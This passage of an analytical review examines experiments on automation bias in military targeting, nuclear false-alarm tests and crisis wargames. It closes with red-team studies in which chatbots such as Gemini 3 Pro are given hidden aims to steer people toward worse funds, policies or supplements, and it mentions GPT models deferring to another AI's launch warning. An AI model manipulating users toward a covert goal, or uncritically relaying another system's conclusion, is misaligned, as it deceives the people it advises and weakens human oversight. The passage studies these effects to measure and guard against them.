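Each participant completed five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in about 45% of them. That makes about 1,580 trials with AI advice for the civilians and 520 for the cadets, which nearly match the totals in the table. The 9.0% and 3.9% are therefore shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and there was no mistake to follow.

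Kahn and colleagues also analysed only the trials in which the advice was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes towards AI and background in it. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). Cadets were still less than half as likely as civilians to follow wrong advice, but both rates are about twice the headline figures. The adjusted rate for cadets, about one in 12, is a better starting point than the headline one in 25 for estimating how often a cadet will accept a mistaken identification.

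These rates probably understate how much wrong advice influences people who would have been right alone, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to change. During practice, the cadets correctly identified 77% of aircraft and the civilians 52%, so the cadets probably started with the right answer more often. Counting only the trials where someone started with the right answer would probably widen the gap between the groups.

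The aversion figures are problematic because Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to match it. Suppose a cadet correctly identifies an aircraft as friendly, hears the AI agree, and keeps the answer. The cadet has not switched, so this definition can classify the cadet as rejecting advice the cadet agreed with.

Kahn and colleagues describe selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their totals are too large to include only those trials. The totals also imply that about 90% of civilians' trials with correct advice count as rejections. For all of these to be real rejections, the civilians' first answers would have to be wrong at least 90% of the time, although guessing would be wrong only half the time. The cadets' first answers would have to be wrong at least 89% of the time, on a task where they scored 77% in practice. The rejections almost certainly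 include many trials in which people agreed with the AI.

The practice scores allow a rough correction. If civilians' first answers were wrong 48% of the time, correct advice would have contradicted them in about 380 trials. They switched in 78 of those, leaving about 300 real rejections of correct advice, compared with 143 cases of following wrong advice. The same calculation for cadets gives about 30 real rejections and 20 cases of following wrong advice. The ratio of rejections to automation bias would then fall from 5:1 to about 2:1 among civilians, and from 11:1 to about 3:2 among cadets. The estimate for cadets is especially uncertain, because a slightly uneven split between correct and wrong advice could erase the difference.

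When advice contradicted their first answer, people probably rejected right advice more readily than they accepted wrong advice, as in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. But the published test greatly exaggerates the difference, and it provides no good evidence that cadets are as averse to algorithms as civilians. The two groups' figures are nearly equal mainly because half of all the advice was right and most people kept their first answer.

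This adviser's opinion was no better than a coin toss, so participants who ignored it entirely would have done no worse on average. "Algorithm aversion" is hardly the right name for that choice. But participants could not have known the adviser's real accuracy, so the experiment does show how willing they were to accept an algorithm's advice when someone else vouched for it.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better than the civilians on wrong advice because of military education and training with AI, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this advantage, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Only 45% of the cadets invited took part, 72% of those who did were men compared with 43% of the civilians, and the civilians came from nine countries.

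The civilians had also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and chatbots came into wide use in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point means the task stayed equally hard, but people's willingness to believe an algorithm could still have changed. Testing a group of young civilians in 2025 would have settled the question.

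Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the young civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In service, a test record is usually some evidence of reliability, but in the experiment the adviser described as tested was no more accurate, so the cadets were responding to the description alone. A manufacturer's exaggerated claim could have the same effect, which is why this result could cause concern even if the training worked.

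In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the experiment can't measure omission errors, in which someone misses a hostile aircraft because an expected alert never came.

### Random advice about simulated strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Their participants completed 12 trials of a simulated drone operation. In each trial they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had as long as they liked to recall which symbol it had carried.

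After the participant's first answer, a robot agreed or disagreed. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible. The robot's opinions were random, so it disagreed half the time whether or not the participant was right. Participants did not learn during the task which answers had been correct.

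In the first experiment, with a university sample of 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the trials where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed their identification 67.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. They changed their decisions about firing at similar rates, 61.9% in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

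If a participant is right 72% of the time and the robot disagrees at random, the robot is wrong in 72% of the disagreements. Accuracy in those trials would have stayed at 72% if participants never changed their answer and fallen to 28% if they always did. The reported drops in accuracy apply only to trials where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people kept their answer about 98% of the time, so accuracy over all 12 trials fell by roughly half as much.

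Participants were more willing to change their minds after identifying a target as an enemy than after identifying one as an ally. The robot's disagreement therefore stopped strikes more easily than it started them, which would limit civilian deaths but could also leave real enemies unharmed. Holbrook and colleagues interpret the difference as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation, and as evidence that participants took the task seriously.

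The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. In the online experiment, people reversed their decisions in 67.9% of disagreements with an expressive humanoid and in 65.1% of those with a camera-equipped machine whose assessments appeared in a text box. The result is therefore relevant to targeting software, which has no face or voice.

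Beliefs about the robot's competence mattered more. People who rated it as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often, and in the second experiment participants on average thought it was better at the task than they were. In the first experiment, people who reversed their decisions had also been less confident at the start, averaging 49% compared with 66% for those who did not.

Given those beliefs, much of the deference was reasonable. The participants trusted the robot more than its accuracy warranted, but they had very little evidence of how accurate it was. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them. But a person who is right 70% of the time would disagree with an adviser who is right 90% of the time in about four trials out of 12. The random robot disagreed in about six, and a difference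 of two is easy to miss.

The task tested memory, and Holbrook and colleagues say they did not mean it to resemble military target identification. None of the results come from a military sample. The experiments are most informative about people who must make a grave decision, have almost nothing to check the advice against, and never find out whether it was right.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

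Military personnel reacted quite differently in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the team built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting, then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI system. The gap was wider when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

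This is the only one of these experiments to combine a realistic targeting system with a large military sample, and it is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's. But it only compares responses to the two sources of advice, without checking whether the advice is correct. Suppose 60% of officers approve a strike on the food trucks when an analyst recommends it, and 50% when the software does. The officers trust the software less, but half of them still approve a strike that would kill the drivers. To detect automation bias, the experimenters would have to include recommendations they knew to be wrong.

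The effect of the explanations is hard to assess for the same reason. The abstract describes them as "explainable AI" features that reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. They are an improvement if they help officers recognise good recommendations, but if they only make the software more convincing, officers will approve more bad strikes as well. In the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people trusted the AI more when its explanations listed ingredients, but they caught fewer of its errors. Closing the gap in approvals therefore doesn't prove that officers' judgment improved.

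According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, only the second experiment included the added source data. If that is right, participants were not randomly assigned to see it, and other differences between the two experiments could have contributed to the change.

The Australian Army Research Centre found that people neither deferred to AI nor avoided it in simulations of battlefield decisions. AI-generated information had no detectable effect, for better or worse, on the choices the researchers observed. They think this was because participants were confident enough in what they could see for themselves. They warn against concluding that such systems will have no effect in real operations, since people may use the information under other conditions. A small effect can also go undetected in an experiment, and it would matter if a system recommended thousands of targets.

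### What officers say they would trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior people about their trust in AI but did not observe their decisions. The October 2023 survey covered officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55, from whom the US military will draw future generals and admirals.

Each officer read nine descriptions of the US Army using AI in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the purpose of the AI, its precision, the degree of human control, the casualties and the regulations that applied. The officers rated their trust in each case on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, the average change in trust when one feature changed measures that feature's effect.

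Average trust was 0.70 for AI with the highest precision and 0.59 for AI with moderate precision. Trust was about 0.07 higher when the AI collected intelligence than when it carried out strikes. Officers also trusted AI more when people kept some control over it and when it was subject to international regulation.

These answers show that senior officers don't trust all military AI equally, and their greater caution about strikes fits the Israeli results. But the descriptions told the officers the outcome, including the casualties and how much the AI had contributed to the mission, which an officer deciding whether to follow an AI recommendation wouldn't yet know.

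Stated trust can also differ from behaviour. The West Point cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians on a general measure of trust in AI, at 0.61 against 0.59, but followed wrong advice less than half as often. Kahn and colleagues also asked about specific beliefs, which a single trust score does not separate. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits, but also more worried about its dangers and more doubtful that it is more accurate than people.

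### Why the results conflict

The experiments define mistakes differently. In the aircraft and drone tasks, advice was wrong if it contradicted a known fact. In the Israeli study, aversion meant approving fewer strikes when the system recommended them than when a human did, regardless of the truth about the target. The Israeli result doesn't refute Holbrook and colleagues, because the same officer could trust software less than an analyst and still accept too many of its errors.

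Some of the results look further apart than they are because the studies calculate their rates differently. In the drone task, participants reversed their decisions in 58% and 67% of disagreements with the AI. In the nine-country survey, participants switched their answers after 23% of all recommendations, but about half of those recommendations agreed with their first answer. Among disagreements alone, the survey's rate could be as high as 46%. That is still lower than in the drone task, but differences in difficulty could explain much of the remaining gap.

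People seem to rely on advice most when they have little else to go on. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol, and they often deferred to the advice. The Australian participants could see the situation and hardly used the advice. The nine-country survey falls between the two, with people switching their answers somewhat more often when parts of the aircraft were hidden. The duty officer who sees only the system's summary of the food trucks is closer to Holbrook's participants, despite having far more training. A colleague watching live video of people loading flour would be better able to resist the system's advice.

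Time pressure explains less of the deference to AI than one might expect. Holbrook's participants deferred most but could deliberate as long as they wanted, while those in the aircraft task had seconds for their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn made that task harder by changing both the time limit and the aircraft's visibility, and report only the combined effect. The effect of time pressure matters because +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that Israeli intelligence officers spent as little as 20 seconds approving a strike, although Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such haste were probably wrong. A much better test would give officers the same recommendations and randomly assign them 20 seconds or ten minutes to decide.

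Training is a plausible reason why military samples deferred less than students and online volunteers, but none of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive it. Kahn and colleagues note that nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. Experience with an accurate system, however, could increase deference. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Precision was also one of the features that raised trust most among Lushenko's officers. Officers may therefore miss the rare mistakes of a system good enough to earn their trust, but no experiment here gave them months of accurate advice before a wrong recommendation.

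The prospect of civilian deaths seems to make people more cautious. Israeli personnel were especially reluctant to act on the system's advice when collateral damage would be high, and Holbrook's participants were slower to abandon an identification of allies than one of enemies. This caution could prevent some wrongful strikes, but only if people know that civilians are at risk. In the food truck case, the system that misidentified the target also produced the low estimate of civilian deaths, so the officer would see no sign of the danger that made the Israeli personnel hesitate.

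## Crisis games and nuclear warning experiments with human players

Researchers test whether people would act on a recommendation to use nuclear weapons by putting them in invented crises. Some studies give one person a warning and a couple of minutes to decide, while others have teams of experienced officials play out a crisis for hours. Most of these studies vary something other than the advice, so they provide limited evidence about AI advisers.

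### A false warning of nuclear attack

For an undergraduate thesis, a student put 113 people in charge of the US response to five imaginary crises with North Korea. In each crisis, participants read 25 early-warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in communications, which might mean North Korea had switched to secure channels before an attack. They had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to launch a nuclear strike first.

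One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, although the experimenter controlled its content. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. For one of the AI groups, the assessments roughly matched what happened all four times. For the other, one assessment wrongly rated a low-risk situation as highly dangerous.

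In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

| Group | Launched a nuclear strike | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% |
| AI with no earlier mistake | 11 of 35 | 31.4% |
| AI with one earlier mistake | 4 of 44 | 9.1% |

The experimenter reported percentages, and the counts in the table are the only ones that match them and add up to 113. After wrong advice, 31% of people launched, compared with about 9% without any AI, so the advice accounts for about 23 percentage points, or only eight additional people. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 41 points, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that the advice caused launches but poor evidence of how many.

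The result may also depend on the number the AI gave. Across all the crises, participants became more likely than not to launch once their own estimate of the risk passed about 61%, and the AI's 67% was just above that. An assessment of 50% might have caused far fewer launches. The AI also recommended a strike, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that recommendation from that of the number.

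The AI based its assessment on the same 25 indicators that participants could read, so it gave them no new facts. But participants had less than two minutes to read the indicators, and might reasonably have believed that an adviser with a perfect record had weighed them better. No group received the same assessment from a human analyst. The experimenter acknowledges that people might have deferred just as much to a credible human. If so, "automation bias" would be the wrong name for their behavior.

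The earlier mistake seems to have protected participants completely, and the experimenter recommends showing officers such failures in training. However, the final crisis was always a false alarm, so a participant who ignored the AI altogether would have done as well as one who had learned to check its claims. The mistake may have made people warier of all advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. A better test would give some participants a final crisis in which the AI correctly warns of an attack that the indicators show only faintly.

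Participants had an average age of 27, and 68% of them reported no significant relevant expertise. Real officers would have more training and might be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They would also be under far more stress, might have thousands of indicators to interpret instead of 25, and might have seen the system be right for years. These differences have opposing effects, so neither 31% nor any simple adjustment of it is a good estimate of what officers would do.

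A separate experiment gave the same crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. When the advising AI had made no earlier mistake, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs of the final crisis and GPT-4 in four. Neither launched without AI advice. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation cited the indicators but did not mention the AI's warning. These models are old, the samples are tiny, and the results are not evidence about people. However, the results do suggest a danger in having one AI review another's warnings, because an officer might see two systems agree without realising that one had accepted the other's conclusion.

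### Why an accurate warning system can mislead

The participants who launched most often had seen the AI be right four times in a row. A real warning system could be right thousands of times in a row and still be wrong the first time it reports an attack, because attacks are so rare.

Suppose an attack is under way during one in every million checks. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of checks made when there is no attack. The table shows what would happen over a billion checks.

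| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 990 | 999,999 | 1,000,989 |
| No alarm | 10 | 998,999,001 | 998,999,011 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The system is right in 99.9% of checks, but only about one in a thousand of its alarms means a real attack. An officer who hears that the system is 99.9% accurate could easily conclude that an alarm is 99.9% likely to be real. Doubting the alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a Soviet system falsely reported American missiles, is therefore not necessarily a sign of algorithm aversion.

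The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds of attack after an alarm = odds before the alarm × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the last term is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, so an alarm makes an attack far more likely than it was before. The resulting probability depends on the starting point. If a severe crisis had already raised the chance of an attack to one in a thousand, the alarm would raise it to about 50%. If the chance was already one in a hundred, the alarm would raise it to about 91%. The officer therefore needs some idea of how likely an attack was before the alarm, which the system's accuracy does not provide.

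A second warning system helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. When two such systems fail independently, an alarm from both raises a one-in-a-million chance of an attack to nearly 50%, but the second alarm adds almost no information if both use the same faulty sensor. The AI in the false-alarm experiment had this weakness because it relied entirely on indicators that participants had already seen.

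A good track record can also lead officers to trust alarms more than they should. With one check an hour, the system in the table would give a false alarm about every six weeks. Officers would soon learn to doubt it and might then ignore a warning of a real attack. If an improved system gave a false alarm in only one of every 100,000 checks, or about once in 11 years, many officers would never see one during their posting. But about ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. These officers would have seen almost nothing but correct reports that no attack was happening, which would tell them very little about whether to believe an alarm.

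### Facing a rival that uses AI

An adversary's AI can also lead an official to make a dangerous decision. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the think tank ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players led Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a territorial dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. CSIS scripted Purple's moves so that every player faced the same escalation, from a standoff to limited missile strikes on the ally and then to widespread conventional attacks that also hit Green's early-warning radars.

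CSIS randomly assigned players to two groups whose briefings differed only in the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group knew how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI, but not how Purple's leaders and military used it. CSIS did not vary whether players received AI advice, and both groups faced a rival that had AI.

This difference in knowledge had no statistically significant effect on how players combined diplomatic, economic and military measures, how forceful their first responses were, which parts of Purple's military network they attacked, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the last round, however, players who did not understand Purple's AI responded with significantly heavier conventional attacks. They argued that a stronger attack now could prevent a larger war.

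CSIS concludes that its results contradict the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The games can't support such a broad conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI. They were also too small to rule out important effects. Players in the same room hear the same arguments, so their answers are not independent. Statisticians allow for this with a formula:

effective number of players = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

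Here *n* is the number of players, *m* is the number in each room, and *ρ* measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the answers within a room are. If the 29 players sat in four rooms and *ρ* was 0.3, they provided about as much information as ten people deciding alone.

The heavier attacks in the last round are only weak evidence that uncertainty about a rival's AI is dangerous, because CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. Even if none of the differences were real, at least one would have about a one-in-four chance of appearing significant, assuming the tests were independent. CSIS calls for more games, including some in which the rival has no AI.

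Some players worried that attacking Purple's communications would cut off its AI from new information, so that the AI would give Purple's leaders worse advice. This concern deserves further study because an army could make its enemy's AI adviser more dangerous without intending to, and tests of the army's own systems would not reveal the problem.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked people in Britain about a more extreme use of AI by a rival. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, a human would order the launch. In the other, Putin has switched on an AI system that would launch automatically if it detected NATO's attack.

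Among 800 members of the public, the automated system raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat by about 12 percentage points. It raised the perceived chance of a launch by mistake, without any NATO attack, by about 13 points. The share strongly opposed to using missiles or aircraft rose from 10.9% to 20%. A repeat of the experiment with about 1,060 people and less dramatic wording confirmed the effects on both perceived risks, but the effect on support for military action was no longer statistically significant.

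Members of Parliament reacted differently. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the figures for 117 of them. Their average estimate of the chance of an accidental launch was 26.3% with human control and 28.2% with automation, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out its threat in the two versions (38.5% and 39.1%, respectively). But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support military action against the automated threat.

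Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, or may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Either way, the MPs' estimates of the danger did not predict what they would support. The comparison with the public is imperfect because each MP read both versions, while each member of the public read only one.

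Nobody in these surveys received AI advice, so the results are not evidence for or against automation bias. They show that the public expects a nuclear system to make more mistakes when a machine controls it, but the same people might not reject a machine's warning if they had less than two minutes to decide.

### What wargames add and what they lose

A survey shows how one person reacts to one description, but in a government an AI warning would reach a group of people who argue about it. A sceptical general might stop a mistake that a lone officer would have made. The group could also make things worse if junior members stayed silent because the most senior person agreed with the software. Only a study of groups can show which happens more often.

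*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) shows how to combine group discussion with random assignment. In its crisis game, 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. The researchers randomly gave each team the ability to hack the rival's nuclear command system, a weakness in its own, both, or neither.

Fear of being hacked did not lead teams to strike first, although many scholars had predicted it would. The greater danger came from teams that could hack their rival, because overconfidence led them to plan more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. Some teams that were vulnerable to hacking tried to compensate by letting lower-ranking commanders or automated systems launch nuclear weapons. Participants in the false-alarm experiment could only launch or hold back, so it could not show whether people would give a machine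 more control.

Wargames also last long enough for early mistakes to have later consequences. A team that puts its forces on alert because of a wrong assessment may frighten its rival into doing the same, and the rival's alert may then seem to confirm the assessment. Asking players only whether they would launch misses this process. After the game, players can explain their reasons in a debriefing, which Panda and Reddie consider essential to learning from a game. But players' explanations aren't always accurate, and people may not realise how much an adviser influenced them.

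The main drawback of these games is that several people must work for hours to produce one independent result. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario of the game by Schneider and colleagues, between 11% and 21% of the teams that could hack their rival launched a nuclear attack. Each condition had about 29 teams, so these percentages represent roughly three to six teams. A couple of unusually aggressive players could noticeably change the result.

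The stakes in these games are also invented. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, argues that people behave more realistically in wargames than in surveys because their choices have consequences within the game. That is plausible, but nobody can check it for nuclear war. Panda and Reddie mention anecdotal signs that players are more willing to use nuclear weapons than real leaders would be. If so, the share of teams that launch is probably too high, but comparing teams with and without AI could still be informative.

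Results also depend on the scenario. Because CSIS had decided in advance that Purple would escalate, the players could not end the crisis through restraint. This kept conditions the same for everyone but made it impossible to learn whether a more cautious strategy would have worked. Rautenbach credits a single game, Proud Prophet, with helping to turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. That 1983 American wargame ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, but one result isn't enough to estimate how often similar crises would end that way.

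### Randomizing advice between teams

To measure the effect of AI advice in a wargame, researchers would have to give it to some teams and not to others. Suppose a power failure shuts down a team's early-warning radar during a crisis, and an adviser wrongly calls it the start of an attack and recommends a strike. Researchers could randomly assign teams to receive this wrong advice from an AI, the same wrong advice from a human staff officer, correct advice from an AI, or no advice. Comparing the first two groups would show whether people defer more to an AI than to a human officer. If the researchers also warned teams about AI, the group with correct advice would show whether the warning made people reject good recommendations too.

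Researchers have to randomly assign whole teams, because a player who sees the advice will tell the others. Players should write down their views before the advice arrives and again after reading it, before the discussion begins, so that researchers can separate the effect of the AI from the effect of colleagues. The rival should follow a script, as in the CSIS games. Otherwise an unusually aggressive rival could make one adviser look worse than another.

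Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of teams would launch without advice and 30% would launch after wrong AI advice, a difference similar to the one in the false-alarm experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 62 teams in each of these two groups. With five players per team, that is about 620 people, more than in the study by Schneider and colleagues. Detecting a smaller effect or adding more groups would require more people.

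No wargame published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned AI advice in this way. Rautenbach has called for games that vary whether teams have AI decision support, and Rautenbach's European Leadership Network page describes doctoral research that uses experimental wargames to study such systems in nuclear crises. The Taiwan wargame with 214 experts randomized the described accuracy of an AI-enabled weapon and the training of its crew, rather than AI advice. In a US Air Force wargame covered by Breaking Defense, new AI tools reportedly made a command staff's decisions seven times faster, but faster decisions are not necessarily safer.

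The closest examples come from the US Army War College. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game in July 2025 in which a team of staff officers used Donovan, a military AI system based on GPT-4o. Donovan proposed a plan that looked sound but didn't account for limits on the team's resources. When the players noticed the problem half an hour later, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the resulting delay.

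In another exercise that month, Army strategists in training had to respond to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final policy was much less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they don't report random assignment in either exercise. The strategists may have resisted the AI's advice completely, or it may have made their policy more aggressive than it would otherwise have been. Determining which happened would require a comparison with teams that faced the same cyberattack without AI.

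## Red-team experiments with advisers that push a hidden aim

If someone has tampered with a targeting system, it may describe food trucks as an ammunition convoy and give a plausible explanation when the duty officer asks about the sacks of flour. To study this danger, researchers instruct an adviser to favour one answer, let people consult it without telling them about the instruction, and compare their choices with those of a control group.

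In several of these experiments, researchers randomly choose which answer the AI favours. The same AI then helps some participants and misleads others, so researchers can measure both effects. The results show how much influence an adviser with a hidden aim would have, but not how often real advisers have one, because the experimenters supplied the aim.

### Steering investors toward the worse fund

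The effect of a steered adviser is easiest to interpret when the decision has a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index. Participants first decided how many of 100 units of experimental money to invest in each of six periods, and only then saw the fees. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value. An investor ends up with

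final value = (amount invested per period − purchase fee) × (1 − percentage fee) × index growth

Index growth is the same for both funds, so the fund that leaves more money after fees is better whatever the market does. For someone investing 50 units, the first fund leaves 43.7 units of each payment and the second 42.7. For someone investing 100 units, the first leaves 89.2 and the second 91.2. Every participant therefore had one right answer, regardless of their attitude to risk.

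The adviser was a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. When the researchers asked it neutrally, it identified the better fund 99% of the time. In the experiment, they told it to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random, and let it find its own arguments. Some investors consulted this chatbot without any mention of anyone's interests. Others knew that it came from their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on their choice. Two other groups consulted human advisers, who earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose the fund they were promoting.

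Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so with each adviser.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest mentioned | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-reported financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The first chatbot raised the share of right answers by about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one. Averaging the two versions hides these effects, because about 61% of the chatbot's users chose correctly overall, close to the 64% of people who did so alone.

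The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than ordinary participants. Its lead over the financial advisers was smaller, and when both promoted the worse fund the difference was not statistically significant. Only 200 investors consulted a financial adviser, too few to determine whether the AI is better than professionals at misleading people. Most of the harm here came from having a biased adviser at all, and the AI added somewhat to it. But a bank can give the same chatbot to millions of customers, which it can't do with a human adviser.

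Knowing that the bank had an interest did not protect people. The warning was vague, however, because investors did not know which fund would earn the bonus.

The chatbot also swayed many people who would have chosen correctly without advice. Among people who had invested 67 units or more, for whom the fund with the lower percentage fee was better, 88% chose correctly on their own, but only 48% did when the chatbot promoted the other fund. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many of these people looked for the lower percentage fee, a common rule of thumb. If so, they were right without fully understanding why, and may have been easy to talk out of the correct choice.

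The investors had little reason to check the arithmetic, because under the experiment's rules choosing the worse fund cost them at most about nine pence on average. Someone choosing a pension would have much more to lose and might check more carefully.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also used decisions with a right answer, but hypothetical ones. Its 233 participants considered situations such as buying a product or handling a conflict, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some consulted a neutral assistant and others an assistant with a hidden aim. In the emotional situations, people shifted to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the hidden-aim assistant and 13% with the neutral one. For the financial situations, the paper reports 61% and 28% in its results but 62% and 36% in its abstract, so the gap was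 about 33 or 26 points.

These gaps are probably larger than the harm relative to having no AI, because the neutral assistant was trying to help. In the Bayreuth fund experiment, the equivalent gap, between the chatbot that promoted the better fund and the one that promoted the worse fund, was 53 points. Only 29 of those points are harm relative to deciding alone. Sabour and colleagues had no group that decided alone, so nobody can divide their gaps this way.

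### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health. The adviser was Gemini 3 Pro.

In the policy experiments, participants said how much they supported a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments to farmers. In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a riskier one. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger but with more drawbacks. The funds and supplements were fictitious.

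Participants gave an initial answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Two-thirds of them then discussed the topic with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while Gemini argued for a side that the researchers had assigned. Under explicit steering, the researchers instructed Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, they gave it the same kind of hidden goal but did not mention the tactics, and they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. The remaining third, the control group, instead read information cards that were also one-sided, such as three points in favour of one fund and three against the other.

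Participants then gave a final answer. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who already leaned toward the assigned side, or was neutral, moved at least half of the remaining distance toward it. They counted a belief as flipped if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

The experiments also tested whether people would act. One test was whether they would commit in principle, by signing a petition in the policy experiments or asking to speak to a professional adviser in the other two. The other test involved money. People could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra bonus on their investment strategy, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants believed these offers were real and learned afterwards that they were not.

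Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 153 people flipped after reading the cards and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. After explicit steering, 327 flipped and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. The odds ratio is 1.87 ÷ 0.54, or about 3.4. The share of people who flipped rose by a smaller factor, from 35% to 65%.

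The table gives all the odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means the conversation and the cards had the same effect.

| Topic | Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strengthened belief | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Policy | Flipped belief | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Policy | Signed petition | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
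| Policy | Donated | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | Strengthened belief | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
| Finance | Flipped belief | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance | Staked bonus | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | Strengthened belief | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
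| Health | Flipped belief | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
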